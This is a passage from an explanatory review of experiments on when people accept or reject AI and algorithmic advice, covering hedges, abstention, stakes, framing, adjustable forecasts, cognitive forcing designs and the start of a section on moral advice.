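In both groups, hedges reduced agreement with wrong advice more than with right advice, so discrimination rose a little. Accuracy also rose, because the AI was right exactly half the time and the two kinds of advice counted equally. A more accurate AI gives people more right advice to reject, so the same hedges could lower accuracy. If people reacted in the same way, a first-person hedge would lower accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raise it by 8.4 points when it was wrong. Hedging at random would therefore stop improving accuracy once the AI was right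 more than about 74% of the time. For general hedges, the limit would be about 57%. These figures are rough, but they are a reason not to put the same warning on every answer from a highly accurate system.

### Do people discard good advice because of a hedge?

One objection to hedging is that people will take it as a sign of incompetence and reject advice they should have followed. The strongest evidence for this comes from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), in which people relied on an answer 96% of the time when it was introduced by "I am certain it's", 68% of the time after "I'm fairly sure it's" and only 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

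But according to Steyvers and colleagues, this was a simulated trivia task that didn't use real AI answers. In Kim's experiment, where people saw full answers with reasons and sources, hedges had much less effect. People still followed correct advice 89% of the time after a first-person hedge and 83% after a general one.

The hedges didn't make the system seem incompetent either. People rated its trustworthiness, including its ability and integrity, almost the same with first-person hedges (3.86 out of 5) as without (3.90). When Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed uncertainty, most people mentioned a difficulty with the particular question, such as conflicting sources. But people were less willing to use the system again when it hedged (2.91 on average, compared with 3.25). Someone who switches from a hedging AI to a more assertive one may end up with worse advice, and a study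 of eight questions wouldn't detect that.

People will also inevitably reject some good advice if hedges are to help. In the first table of this section, the person with the informative AI keeps her own answer on 50 of every 100 questions. On about 10 of those, the AI is right and she is wrong, but on about 12 the reverse is true. A researcher who counted only the 10 would conclude that the labels made her underrely on the AI, but she gets more questions right than if she had followed it on all 50.

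### When the AI gives no answer

An AI can also withhold its advice when it is unsure, which researchers call abstention. This prevents people from following its least reliable answers, but it also withholds many good ones, because the AI's confidence is an imperfect guide to which answers are right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* gives the example of a model that is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce errors to 5% of the answers it gives, the model would have to discard more than half of its right answers, and it would answer fewer than 40 out of 100 questions.

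Abstention may also change how people respond to the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each had two good options and two or three bad ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. They never found out whether they or the AI had been right.

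One group received advice from the AI on every decision. The other group had read that the AI would give advice when it was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" on two decisions that the researchers picked at random from the third to the sixth. On the last two decisions, both groups received advice under the same conditions, and the AI always recommended a good option. The table shows how often people switched to that option.

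| Self-rated financial expertise | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant, but the fall among people who didn't consider themselves experts could be due to chance. How expert people thought they were predicted how they reacted to abstention, but the accuracy of their first answers didn't.

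Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from becoming less likely to accept advice when their first answer was wrong. Those who always got advice accepted it in 57% of such cases early on and 41% later, while those whose AI sometimes abstained accepted it in 61% early on and 67% later.

Wolczynski and colleagues think that self-rated experts get tired of comparing the AI's view with their own. Those whose AI sometimes abstained did report less mental effort, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the increase in acceptance. Alternatively, the constant advice may have been annoying. Instead of the two abstentions, the other group got two recommendations that could push people from one good option to another for no benefit. The researchers found no sign that such disagreements put experts off the AI's advice, but with only 115 self-rated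 experts, the study could easily have missed an effect.

Random abstention helps isolate how people react to an AI that sometimes gives no advice. If the AI had abstained only when it was unsure, its remaining advice would have been better, and people might have accepted more of it for that reason. But the design can't show whether people learn anything from an abstention that signals uncertainty. It also can't show whether they would get better at rejecting the AI's wrong advice, because all of its advice was correct.

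If the AI abstained when it was uncertain, the self-rated experts' greater willingness to accept its remaining advice would be easier to justify, and any reluctance among the others would harm them more. People would also have to answer the hardest questions without the AI's help, which matters most for those who know least.

Two experiments in which the AI didn't abstain at random give mixed results. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) used real data from wildlife conservation and an AI that left cases to people when its predictions were unreliable. People were significantly more accurate when they knew the AI had left a case to them but didn't see what it would have predicted. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), an AI withheld predictions that were likely to mislead clinicians. This undid part of the harm from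 its inaccurate predictions, but clinicians who knew the AI had abstained made more false negative errors, missing something that was there. Some may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that there was nothing to find.

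## Do people defer less when more is at stake?

Higher stakes don't always make people defer less to AI advice. People choosing an advisor in advance tend to lean more toward a human when the consequences could be serious. But once they have an AI's answer, higher stakes sometimes lead them to reject more of its mistakes and sometimes to accept more. High stakes can be a good reason to check advice or act cautiously, though they don't make the advice any less likely to be right.

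### Choosing an advisor in advance

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) had 143 students at a German university imagine running a business that offers a service. Each student chose either a human expert with a 60% chance of success or an algorithm with a 70% chance to carry it out. A draw from a pack of ten cards determined whether the service succeeded, and the student earned €4 if it did. Failure could have serious consequences for three of the six services: driving passengers, reading MRI scans and evaluating criminal case files. The others were arranging dates, choosing recipes for meal boxes and forecasting the weather.

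In the grave scenarios, 49% of students chose the human expert, compared with 29% in the trivial ones. Filiz and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because they expected people to think harder about serious decisions and so choose the algorithm, which had the better odds. They call the result a tragedy, since people avoided the algorithm most where its higher success rate would do the most good.

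The stakes can't justify this choice. Students could not decline to choose or ask for a second opinion, so the option that succeeded more often was better, however bad a failure would be. Some students may have doubted the figures, or imagined that an algorithm's failures would be worse than a person's, such as a driverless car crashing where a human driver would only get lost.

But the six services differ in more than their consequences. Weather forecasters already relied heavily on computers in 2020, when the experiment took place, while few people had ever ridden in a driverless car. Criminal cases also raise moral questions that recipes don't. The researchers tried to address this by dividing the services into two groups of three in all ten possible ways. The split by gravity gave the clearest difference, but the split by how common automation already was only just missed statistical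 significance. Regrouping only six services can't separate the effect of gravity from the effects of everything that goes with it. Even the division into grave and trivial was rough, as students rated the recipes 7.9 out of 10 for seriousness and the criminal files 8.7.

Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026, *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*) fixed this problem by keeping the decision the same and changing only how much was at stake. They asked 150 students to imagine managing a large company that needed outside help with a complex decision. Students could rely on either an experienced management consultant, who handled such decisions successfully in 60 out of 100 cases, or a computer program, which did so in 70. Half read that the decision would barely affect the company's profits, and the other half read that a failure would threaten the company's existence.

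The share of people who chose the consultant was 17% when the consequences were minor and 31% when they were grave. If the consequences had no effect, a gap at least this large would turn up about 6% of the time (p = 0.056), which is just short of the usual threshold for significance. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 27 percentage points, so the effect could be large or negligible.

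Filiz and colleagues report a stronger result for the 99 business students, of whom 12% chose the consultant when the consequences were minor and 36% when they were grave (p = 0.008). They suggest that these students were more familiar with business decisions. However, their stated hypothesis was about all the students, and subtracting the business students from the totals shows that the other 51 chose the consultant less often when the consequences were grave (6 of 28) than when they were minor (7 of 23). Grave consequences might affect business students and engineers differently, but chance more likely exaggerated the effect in one group and hid it in the other.

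In *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?*, an overlapping team (Bizer, Filiz and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the fear of losing money has a similar effect. They first gave 200 students a tedious coding task. Half earned €5 and then stood to lose €3 on an investment, while the other half earned €2 and stood to gain €3. Everyone would therefore end up with either €5 or €2, with a 70% chance of €5 if they chose an algorithm and a 60% chance if they chose a human expert. Of the students facing a loss, 23% chose the human, compared with 9% of those facing a gain. The sums were identical, so the difference comes from how threatening the decision felt.

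All three experiments used students at the same university, and the last two took place in the same two weeks. Saragih and Morrison studied other participants and found the reverse. They gave 218 people hypothetical choices between an algorithm's advice and a human expert's, on decisions ranging from choosing a film to escaping a bush fire. People said they were more likely to take the algorithm's advice when the decision mattered more, especially when the algorithm had a far better record than the expert. A lead of ten percentage points, as in the German experiments, may be too small to have this effect. But Saragih and Morrison also compared decisions of different kinds, so their result has the same weakness as the result from the six services.

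### Revising a diagnosis

In these experiments, people chose an advisor without seeing its advice. Johnson's experiment with the invented disease instead looked at how people used an AI's recommendations. Participants had to diagnose the disease if a creature's X-ray showed at least two of its symptoms. They first judged all 40 X-rays alone, then saw the AI's advice, which was right for 28 of them.

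The 24 people in the low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and the treatment low-risk. They expected a bonus of £1.50, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. The 28 people in the high-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening and the treatment invasive, and saw a warning on the screen. They expected £4.50, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90%. (Everyone got the full £4.50 in the end.)

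Johnson predicted that the high-stakes group would take longer, diagnose more accurately and repeat fewer of the AI's mistakes. They took longer but were no more accurate, and when the AI was wrong, they made the wrong diagnosis more often than the low-stakes group.

The figures for cases where a person and the AI initially disagreed show what went wrong. In the high-stakes group, people whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's right answer in a median of 67% of cases. People whose first answer was right kept it against wrong advice in a median of only 33%, which means they gave it up in about 67%. They therefore followed right and wrong advice about equally often, and their discrimination was close to zero. The low-stakes group did hardly better, with about 61% for right advice and 58% for wrong. (These are medians across people, so the comparison is approximate.)

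Higher stakes seem to have made people defer slightly more without helping them tell good advice from bad, but the evidence for the increase is weak. The difference between the groups in how often they kept a right answer has a p-value of 0.054. The AI was wrong on only 12 pictures, so each person's score is based on at most 12 cases. Both groups also rated the importance of the diagnoses at a median of 5 out of 5, which makes it doubtful that the high-stakes group felt much more was at stake. If they did, the experiment can't show whether the money, the accuracy target or the description of the disease was responsible.

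Someone who always copied the AI would have missed the high-stakes bonus. The AI was right on 70% of the pictures, both in the experiment and in a practice set where participants saw the correct diagnoses. According to the instructions, the bonus fell to zero if a participant's accuracy dropped to 75%.

Taking longer didn't help the high-stakes group either. With low stakes, people who spent more time on a picture were more likely to keep their own answer, whether it was right or wrong. Johnson reports that with high stakes, people who took longer deferred more to wrong advice. But the paper's estimates imply a weaker result, that time had almost no connection with whether people in this group kept a right answer. The link between time and deference is also hard to interpret because people presumably spend longer on pictures that confuse them.

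### Saying "I don't know"

Johnson's participants had to give a diagnosis, but in many situations a cautious person can decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still decline when an AI offers them an answer. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always say they didn't know. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about, so that the language model they used would almost always get them wrong.

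In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6%. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. No money depended on the answers in either experiment. In the other three, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and earned or lost nothing if they said they didn't know. The table shows the share of questions that people declined to answer and the share they got right.

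| How people got the AI's advice | Payments | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| On request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| On request, with payment reminders | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, with payment reminders | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatically, with payment reminders | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
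| Automatically, with payment reminders | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

(Only the participants who could win or lose money saw the reminders.)

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the AI must have led some of them away from right answers they would otherwise have given. Payments helped a little. People asked for advice less often (about 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the experiment with reminders) and got more answers right, but they still declined far fewer questions than people without AI.

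Confidence helps explain why. In the one experiment that measured it, average confidence without payments was 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with it. With payments, the averages were 38 and 74. Since a right answer earned as much as a wrong one cost, it made sense for people who were 74% sure to answer, but their confidence was far too high. In the experiment with reminders, people with AI lost roughly 6 cents per question on average and people without it lost half a cent, when saying "I don't know" every time would have lost them nothing.

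Nobody told the participants that the researchers had chosen questions the AI would get wrong, and someone who has often received good answers from a chatbot has some reason to trust it on films. The experiments show how people behave when an AI is unexpectedly bad at something, which can also happen outside the laboratory.

Because almost all of the advice was wrong, the experiments can't show whether payments helped people tell right advice from wrong or only made them defer less. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether people looked up answers elsewhere, but searching probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because in the last two experiments payments raised accuracy only among people with AI.

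### Rewards, feedback and deadlines

To test whether incentives help people tell good advice from bad, an experiment needs an AI that is sometimes right. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let people consult ChatGPT while they solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. The best-known puzzle of this type says that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, then asks what the ball costs. Many people answer 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others.

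In their first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71% of the puzzles where it was set to be right and 32% of those where it was set to be wrong. When they consulted it, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

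They then tested two ways of changing this behaviour. In one experiment, they gave half of 485 people only 30 seconds per puzzle. In another, they paid half of 450 people 20 cents for each right answer, along with an entry in a $20 lottery, and told them after every puzzle whether their answer was right. The table covers the cases where people consulted the chatbot.

| Condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Discrimination |
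|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| 30-second limit | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| No rewards or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Rewards and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

Rewards and feedback together led people to follow slightly more of the right advice and much less of the wrong advice, which raised discrimination by about 27 points. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

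The experiment can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the feedback. Because the chatbot's errors were random, people couldn't use feedback on earlier puzzles to predict which later answers would be wrong, but they could learn from it that the chatbot, or their own reasoning, sometimes failed. Knowing this is useful when answers are easy to check. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, for example, if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20 instead of $1.10.

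Some of the improvement therefore probably came from people working out the answer themselves rather than deferring more wisely. On a puzzle that everyone had to solve without the chatbot, 64% of people with rewards and feedback were right, compared with 42% of the others. This is still a benefit, but only for problems that people can solve themselves if they make the effort.

Deadlines matter because serious decisions are often urgent. With only 30 seconds, people doing puzzles followed less of the right advice and about as much of the wrong advice. The drop in their ability to tell right advice from wrong could be due to chance (p = 0.10), although the time limit clearly made them worse at the puzzles overall. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that when people saw the AI's advice before answering, overreliance was 51% without time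 pressure and 56% with it, a difference that could also be due to chance.

### Why would the stakes matter?

One reason people may defer less to AI when more is at stake is that they want to avoid blame. If a company fails, its manager may find it easier to defend having taken a respected consultant's advice than having trusted a computer program. Johnson suggests that people might also follow an AI more when a lot is at stake, because doing so spreads the responsibility. But if the wish to avoid blame can explain both rejecting an AI and following it, we need separate evidence about which choice people think others will accept.

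In the main experiment by Aghazadeh and colleagues, participants estimated the value of a house, either to decide whether to sell it or to report its value on a loan application, where they could expect more scrutiny. When participants saw no accuracy figure for the advisor, they gave an algorithm's advice more weight in the loan application than in the decision to sell. In a follow-up experiment, people preferred an algorithm over a human more strongly when their goal was to be objective than when it was to be accurate. So pressure to justify a decision can push people toward an algorithm, presumably because it seems impartial. The experiments by Filiz, Johnson and their colleagues didn't vary whether anyone would review the decisions, so they don't directly test whether blame explains their results.

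High stakes might also make people doubt their own judgment and lean more on advice. The creatures' symptoms were hard to read, and Johnson thinks this may have made it difficult for people under pressure to confirm their own diagnoses. The film experiments give this idea little support, since payments raised the confidence of people without AI from 30 to 38 and made no clear difference to people with AI. But a real risk to someone's life might shake people's confidence even if the risk of losing 10 cents doesn't. Self-doubt can't explain why students preferred the management consultant, because they couldn't rely on their own judgment in that study.

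A third possibility is that people try harder when more is at stake, but often put the effort into the wrong thing. *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, by Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, describes experiments from 1986 and 1990 in which financial incentives seemed to draw people into unproductive work of their own when they would have done better to rely on an algorithm. But they report that in their own experiment, in which almost 1,500 people estimated prices, those whose pay depended on their performance spent longer on the task and relied more on the algorithm's advice than those with fixed pay. So people who try harder may defer either more or less.

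Whether extra effort helps people tell good advice from bad probably depends on what it lets them find out. With another minute on the bat-and-ball puzzle, a person can prove that the AI is wrong, but with another minute on an ambiguous picture she may only become more confused, and if she has no way to settle the matter, she may easily accept the AI's answer. This explanation fits the contrast between Shaw and Nave's results and Johnson's better than the other two do. But the experiments also differ in feedback, payments and task difficulty, so a proper test would vary the stakes and the ease of checking within one experiment.

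Effort doesn't explain the choice of advisor, because it takes very little effort to see that 70% is more than 60%. If grave consequences do lead people to choose the human advisor, the reason is more likely a feeling about who should make such decisions, or doubt that the stated success rates apply.

### Small payments and imagined disasters

"Stakes" means quite different things in these experiments. In the experiment with the management consultant, a student earned €1 for a success whether the company's survival or a tiny change in profits depended on it. The bankruptcy was imaginary, and choosing the consultant cost the student an average of 10 cents in both cases, so a student who felt that a human should make such decisions could act on that feeling at almost no cost. A manager whose own job depended on the result might weigh the success rates differently.

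The payments in the film and puzzle experiments were real and not negligible for online studies, but they were so small that they mainly gave people a reason to pay attention. In the film experiments, people could win or lose at most 60 cents, compared with a basic fee of £0.30. Losing 60 cents involves no guilt, no harm to anyone else and no need to explain the mistake to a boss. Experiments with such payments can test whether people use advice better when they care about being right, but they reveal little about what people do when they are afraid. Simulations of life-and-death decisions, covered in a later section, come closer to that, though participants know that nobody will really die.

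Researchers could combine the two kinds of stakes by paying more when the imagined consequences are worse. Filiz and colleagues considered this for their first experiment but expected that paying €8 instead of €4 would make little difference, because each student saw only one scenario and would have nothing to compare the payment with. They may be right, but even a loss of €8 is much less serious than a wrongful conviction.

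## Does the way advice is presented change deference?

Designers can choose how to describe an AI and when its advice appears, though they usually can't change what is at stake for users. People are more willing to use an AI when it is described favourably or when they are allowed to adjust its output, but there is little sign that either helps them notice its mistakes. Making people think before they accept an answer helps them reject wrong answers, though they also seem to reject some right ones.

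### The newcomer and the established method

In many experiments on algorithm aversion, the algorithm is a new alternative to the usual human decision-maker, so people may partly be reacting to the change. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested this idea in two studies with 1,199 people.

In one study, participants read about a college where either an admissions officer or a computer program was the established way to review applications. The established method had been used for ten years, 85% of the field used it, and the system depended on it. A state commission then tested either the officer or the program on 100 old applications, including 30 from students who had failed to graduate. The one it tested missed 16 of those 30. The other study used a similar scenario about a company checking loudspeakers, where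 the human or the algorithm missed 12 of 30 faulty ones.

Participants rated how serious the mistake was and how concerned they were about continued use of the method, each on a scale from 1 to 6. The table shows the average of the two ratings (higher numbers are harsher) and the share of people who still recommended the method that had made the errors.

| Scenario | Established method | Rating of human's errors | Rating of algorithm's errors | Still recommended human | Still recommended algorithm |
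|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Human | 4.23 | 5.01 | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions | Algorithm | 4.60 | 4.91 | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers | Human | 4.68 | 5.36 | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers | Algorithm | 4.93 | 5.16 | 7% | 31% |

In the admissions study, the gap between ratings of the human and the algorithm shrank from 0.78 to 0.31 when the algorithm was the established method. Most of the change came from harsher ratings of the human, which rose by 0.37, while ratings of the algorithm fell by 0.10. So the framing did more to make people intolerant of human error than to make them forgive the algorithm.

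The recommendations changed much more than the ratings, perhaps because the framing gave people a practical reason to keep the established method. Replacing something a whole system depends on is disruptive. Participants also never learned how well the untested alternative would have done.

All of these participants were bystanders judging errors described to them, so the studies measure what people will tolerate from an institution's algorithm. That may differ from how much weight they would give its advice.

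### Saying that an algorithm learns

Participants in Dietvorst's experiments on business school applicants thought that people learn from mistakes better than models do. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, tried to correct this belief in seven studies. Walsh, in *Building Trust with the Algorithms in Our Lives*, describes one in which participants chose whether a psychologist or an algorithm would better evaluate someone's personality. With no further information, about three quarters chose the psychologist. Another group saw that both had improved from 60% to 80% correct over a year, and 66% of them chose the algorithm.

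The two records were identical, so they gave no reason to think that the algorithm was more accurate. Perhaps people already expected a psychologist to improve, and so learned more from the algorithm's record. But the first group saw no performance figures, so the change could also come from learning that the algorithm was right 80% of the time, whether or not it had improved.

A single word may be enough to change how much people defer to an algorithm. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) describes five experiments in which 1,167 people did financial or health-related tasks for money. People used an algorithm more when it was labelled "learning". Once its accuracy passed a certain threshold, further improvements also raised use of the labelled algorithm more than use of the unlabelled one. The label may therefore help people calibrate how much they defer to different algorithms, but it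 wouldn't help them work out which of an algorithm's answers to doubt.

A true claim that an algorithm has learned can still mislead people. An algorithm that has improved from 50% to 60% accuracy has learned, but a person who is right 70% of the time should usually overrule it.

### An AI that sounds understanding

Tone can also raise deference. Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026), in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, asked 462 working adults to make six comparisons of population size. After each answer, an AI recommended the option that the participant hadn't chosen. For a randomly chosen group, the AI also acknowledged the participant's perspective and called the first answer understandable. The other group got the same recommendation in neutral terms.

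The understanding tone multiplied the odds of switching by 1.5 when the AI was wrong and by 1.8 when it was right. If people would otherwise switch 40% of the time, they would switch about 50% of the time when the advice was wrong and 55% when it was right. The difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29), so the tone clearly raised deference but may not have helped people tell right advice from wrong. In Jones's experiments, the chatbot's arguments persuaded far more people than a one-line hint did, and they also increased its influence regardless of its track record.

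### Letting people adjust the output

People are much more willing to use a model if they can change its answers. In an experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), 288 people predicted the percentile ranks of 20 high school students on a maths test. They knew that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most had to decide in advance whether to use the model or rely entirely on themselves. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

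A second experiment, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Permitted adjustment | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

Moving a forecast by 2 percentiles makes little difference when the model is typically off by 17.5. People seem to want some control, but not necessarily much. In a supplementary study, people also preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them, so this isn't specific to algorithms.

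Participants who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts, which Dietvorst and colleagues attribute to more of them using it. They had little basis for correcting its errors, since they saw only the facts about each student that the model already used. A limit on adjustments can be a problem for someone who knows something the model doesn't. If the shopkeeper who knew about the street festival could have adjusted the algorithm's forecast by only 10, she could have raised it only to 110, when sales were 150.

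*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with a different task. It asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time, with a model whose average error was about 80 bikes. The share of people who chose to use the model was 51% when they couldn't change its predictions and 74% when they could adjust them by up to 50 bikes. A third group saw every prediction and could change it freely. Average errors in the three groups were 128, 110 and 100 bikes, so even the best group would probably have done better by copying the model.

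Of the 280 people, 68 beat the model, and 67 of those had access to its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that these users found and corrected the model's shortcomings. But 165 people could see and change the predictions, so even if all 67 were in that group, about 60% of the group failed to beat the model. People who make small random changes to a model's predictions will also sometimes beat it by luck.

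### Interventions against aversion

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025), the broadest review of interventions against algorithm aversion, combined 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments. The average effect was small, at 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting in which people encountered the algorithm worked best, at 0.55.

Capogrosso and colleagues recommend more research on two such changes: telling people how many others found an algorithm useful, and describing the task as more objective. Neither would help someone recognise a wrong answer. The meta-analysis measures success by how much aversion falls. Reducing aversion is a reasonable goal when the algorithm is more accurate than its users, as it was in the student and bicycle experiments, but it would lower accuracy if the algorithm were less accurate than they are.

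### Thinking before accepting

Some designs aim to make people more critical. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgments, and researchers call such techniques cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time.

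In the ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove. It combines the three forcing designs because they didn't differ measurably.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
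|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs cut overreliance by 16 percentage points but hardly changed overall accuracy. The AI was right on three quarters of the pictures, so these figures imply that people followed its right suggestions about 72% of the time in the ordinary designs and 67% in the forcing ones. These rates include people who would have given the AI's answer anyway. Discrimination, the gap between how often people followed right and wrong suggestions, rose from about 8 points to 19. But right suggestions outnumbered wrong ones three to one, so the roughly 5-point drop in following right suggestions cancelled most of the gain from following fewer wrong ones.

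If people reacted the same way to a more accurate AI, the forcing designs would start to make their decisions less accurate once the AI was right more than about 80% of the time. A designer could avoid some of this loss by making people stop and think only when the AI is unsure, if its confidence helps predict whether it is right.

The benefit was also smaller for the whole task, in which people had to choose both the ingredient to remove and the best replacement. The forcing designs reduced overreliance only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance, but the share of fully right answers when the AI was wrong rose from 3% to 9%. Most of this rise came from people who said they enjoy mental effort.

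Users may not like the forcing designs, which they rated as more complex. People who liked or trusted a system more also tended to do worse when its AI was wrong, so a company that picks the version its users prefer could end up with the one in which they miss more of the AI's mistakes.

Newer AI systems often produce a plan and a long draft, which take more effort to check than a single suggestion. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task before judging whether its draft was ready. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to their mental load. Asking what would happen if a key step changed was less effective, although users thought it more helpful. Combining the two questions brought no extra benefit.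 As in the meal study, overreliance could have fallen partly because people became more suspicious of everything the AI produced.

Answering first may matter more for numerical estimates, because seeing a figure can pull people's own estimates toward it. In the experiment on maths scores, people who saw the model's forecast before giving their own gave forecasts an average of 8 percentiles from it, compared with 19 for people who didn't see it. Dietvorst and colleagues suspect that the first group anchored on the model's figure. That improved their accuracy here, but would have reduced it if the model had been worse. The comparison also can't separate the effect of seeing the forecast early from the effect of seeing it at all.

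### Why explanations often disappoint

Explanations are meant to show people where an AI's reasoning goes wrong. In the meal experiment, the AI erred when it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, and the screen listed the ingredients it had recognised. People could have noticed that, say, the rice was missing by comparing the list with the picture. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw this information from the start found the right ingredient only 8% of the time, far less often than people with no AI.

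Buçinca and colleagues think that people rarely examine each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent. If so, people need a reason to verify an answer, even when verifying it is easy. The forcing designs, which used the same explanations, seem to have given some people that reason.

Other explanations give people little to check. Half of the participants in the bicycle experiment saw charts of how temperature, time of day and four other factors affected the model's predictions. The charts described how the model worked in general, so they didn't directly show when a particular prediction was wrong. Among participants who had to choose whether to use the model, 64% of those who saw the charts used it, compared with 60% of those who didn't. Average errors were 109 bikes with the charts and 116 without. Both differences could be due to chance, and Bohlen and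 colleagues estimate that they would have needed 1,289 people to reliably detect such a small effect on accuracy.

Explanations may work better if they leave the user something to do. Ghosh and colleagues describe earlier research on partial and contrastive explanations. Partial explanations withhold some of the AI's reasoning so that users have to reconstruct it, while contrastive explanations give the AI's reasons for preferring one option to a plausible alternative. Both have reduced overreliance, in some cases without lowering accuracy.

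### Is favourable framing manipulation?

If a company gives its AI an understanding tone to make its advice more persuasive, the tone influences users without giving them any reason to think the advice is right. One can object that this is manipulation even if the advice is good, because the same tone would have moved users toward bad advice too.

A defender can reply that no presentation is neutral. Every advisor has to be described somehow, use some tone, and give its advice at some point in the process. Tariq and colleagues draw on research showing that people favour whatever option they see as the default. Their studies presented either the human or the algorithm as the established method, with no neutral version for comparison, and one description is as much a framing as the other. If people judge algorithms too harshly to begin with, a favourable description might correct that bias.

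The reply shows that designers can't avoid influencing people, but some kinds of influence are still easier to defend than others. An honest record of improvement from 60% to 80% is evidence about the quality of the advice, and a bad system couldn't truthfully claim it. Ten years of use is weaker evidence, since organisations sometimes keep bad systems. An AI's remark that a user's first answer was understandable is no evidence at all about which place has more people. (Hiding or disclosing that ethical advice comes from an AI raises a related problem.)

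Correcting a bias also requires knowing how large it is. Reluctance to accept AI seems to be fading, so a framing strong enough to offset it a few years ago might now produce too much trust. It also isn't clear that people should be more tolerant of an admissions program that has just missed 16 of 30 failing students.

Framing can be deceptive even when it encourages caution. During the 30-second wait in the meal experiment, the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image, but there was no real AI. A product could impose the same delay and explain the real reason, though people might then react differently.

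Letting people adjust a model's forecasts is harder to judge. Participants who could change the forecasts by only 2 percentiles had real but slight control. They knew the limit, so they weren't deceived, and they did better as a result. But in the third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts were more likely to believe that it was better than they were, although its accuracy was the same for everyone. They were right about this model, but the same small concession could presumably lead people to trust a model that was worse than they were. Designers should therefore have good evidence that a model outperforms its users before letting them adjust its forecasts in this way.

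## Do people follow AI advice on moral questions?

Many people change their answers to moral questions after reading an AI's advice, even though people often say they don't want machines to settle such questions. In most experiments, they respond to the AI's advice much as they respond to the same advice from a person.

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) found that people were reluctant to let machines make moral decisions in legal, medical and other settings. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, summarise the result by saying that people prefer humans to be responsible when a decision raises ethical questions.

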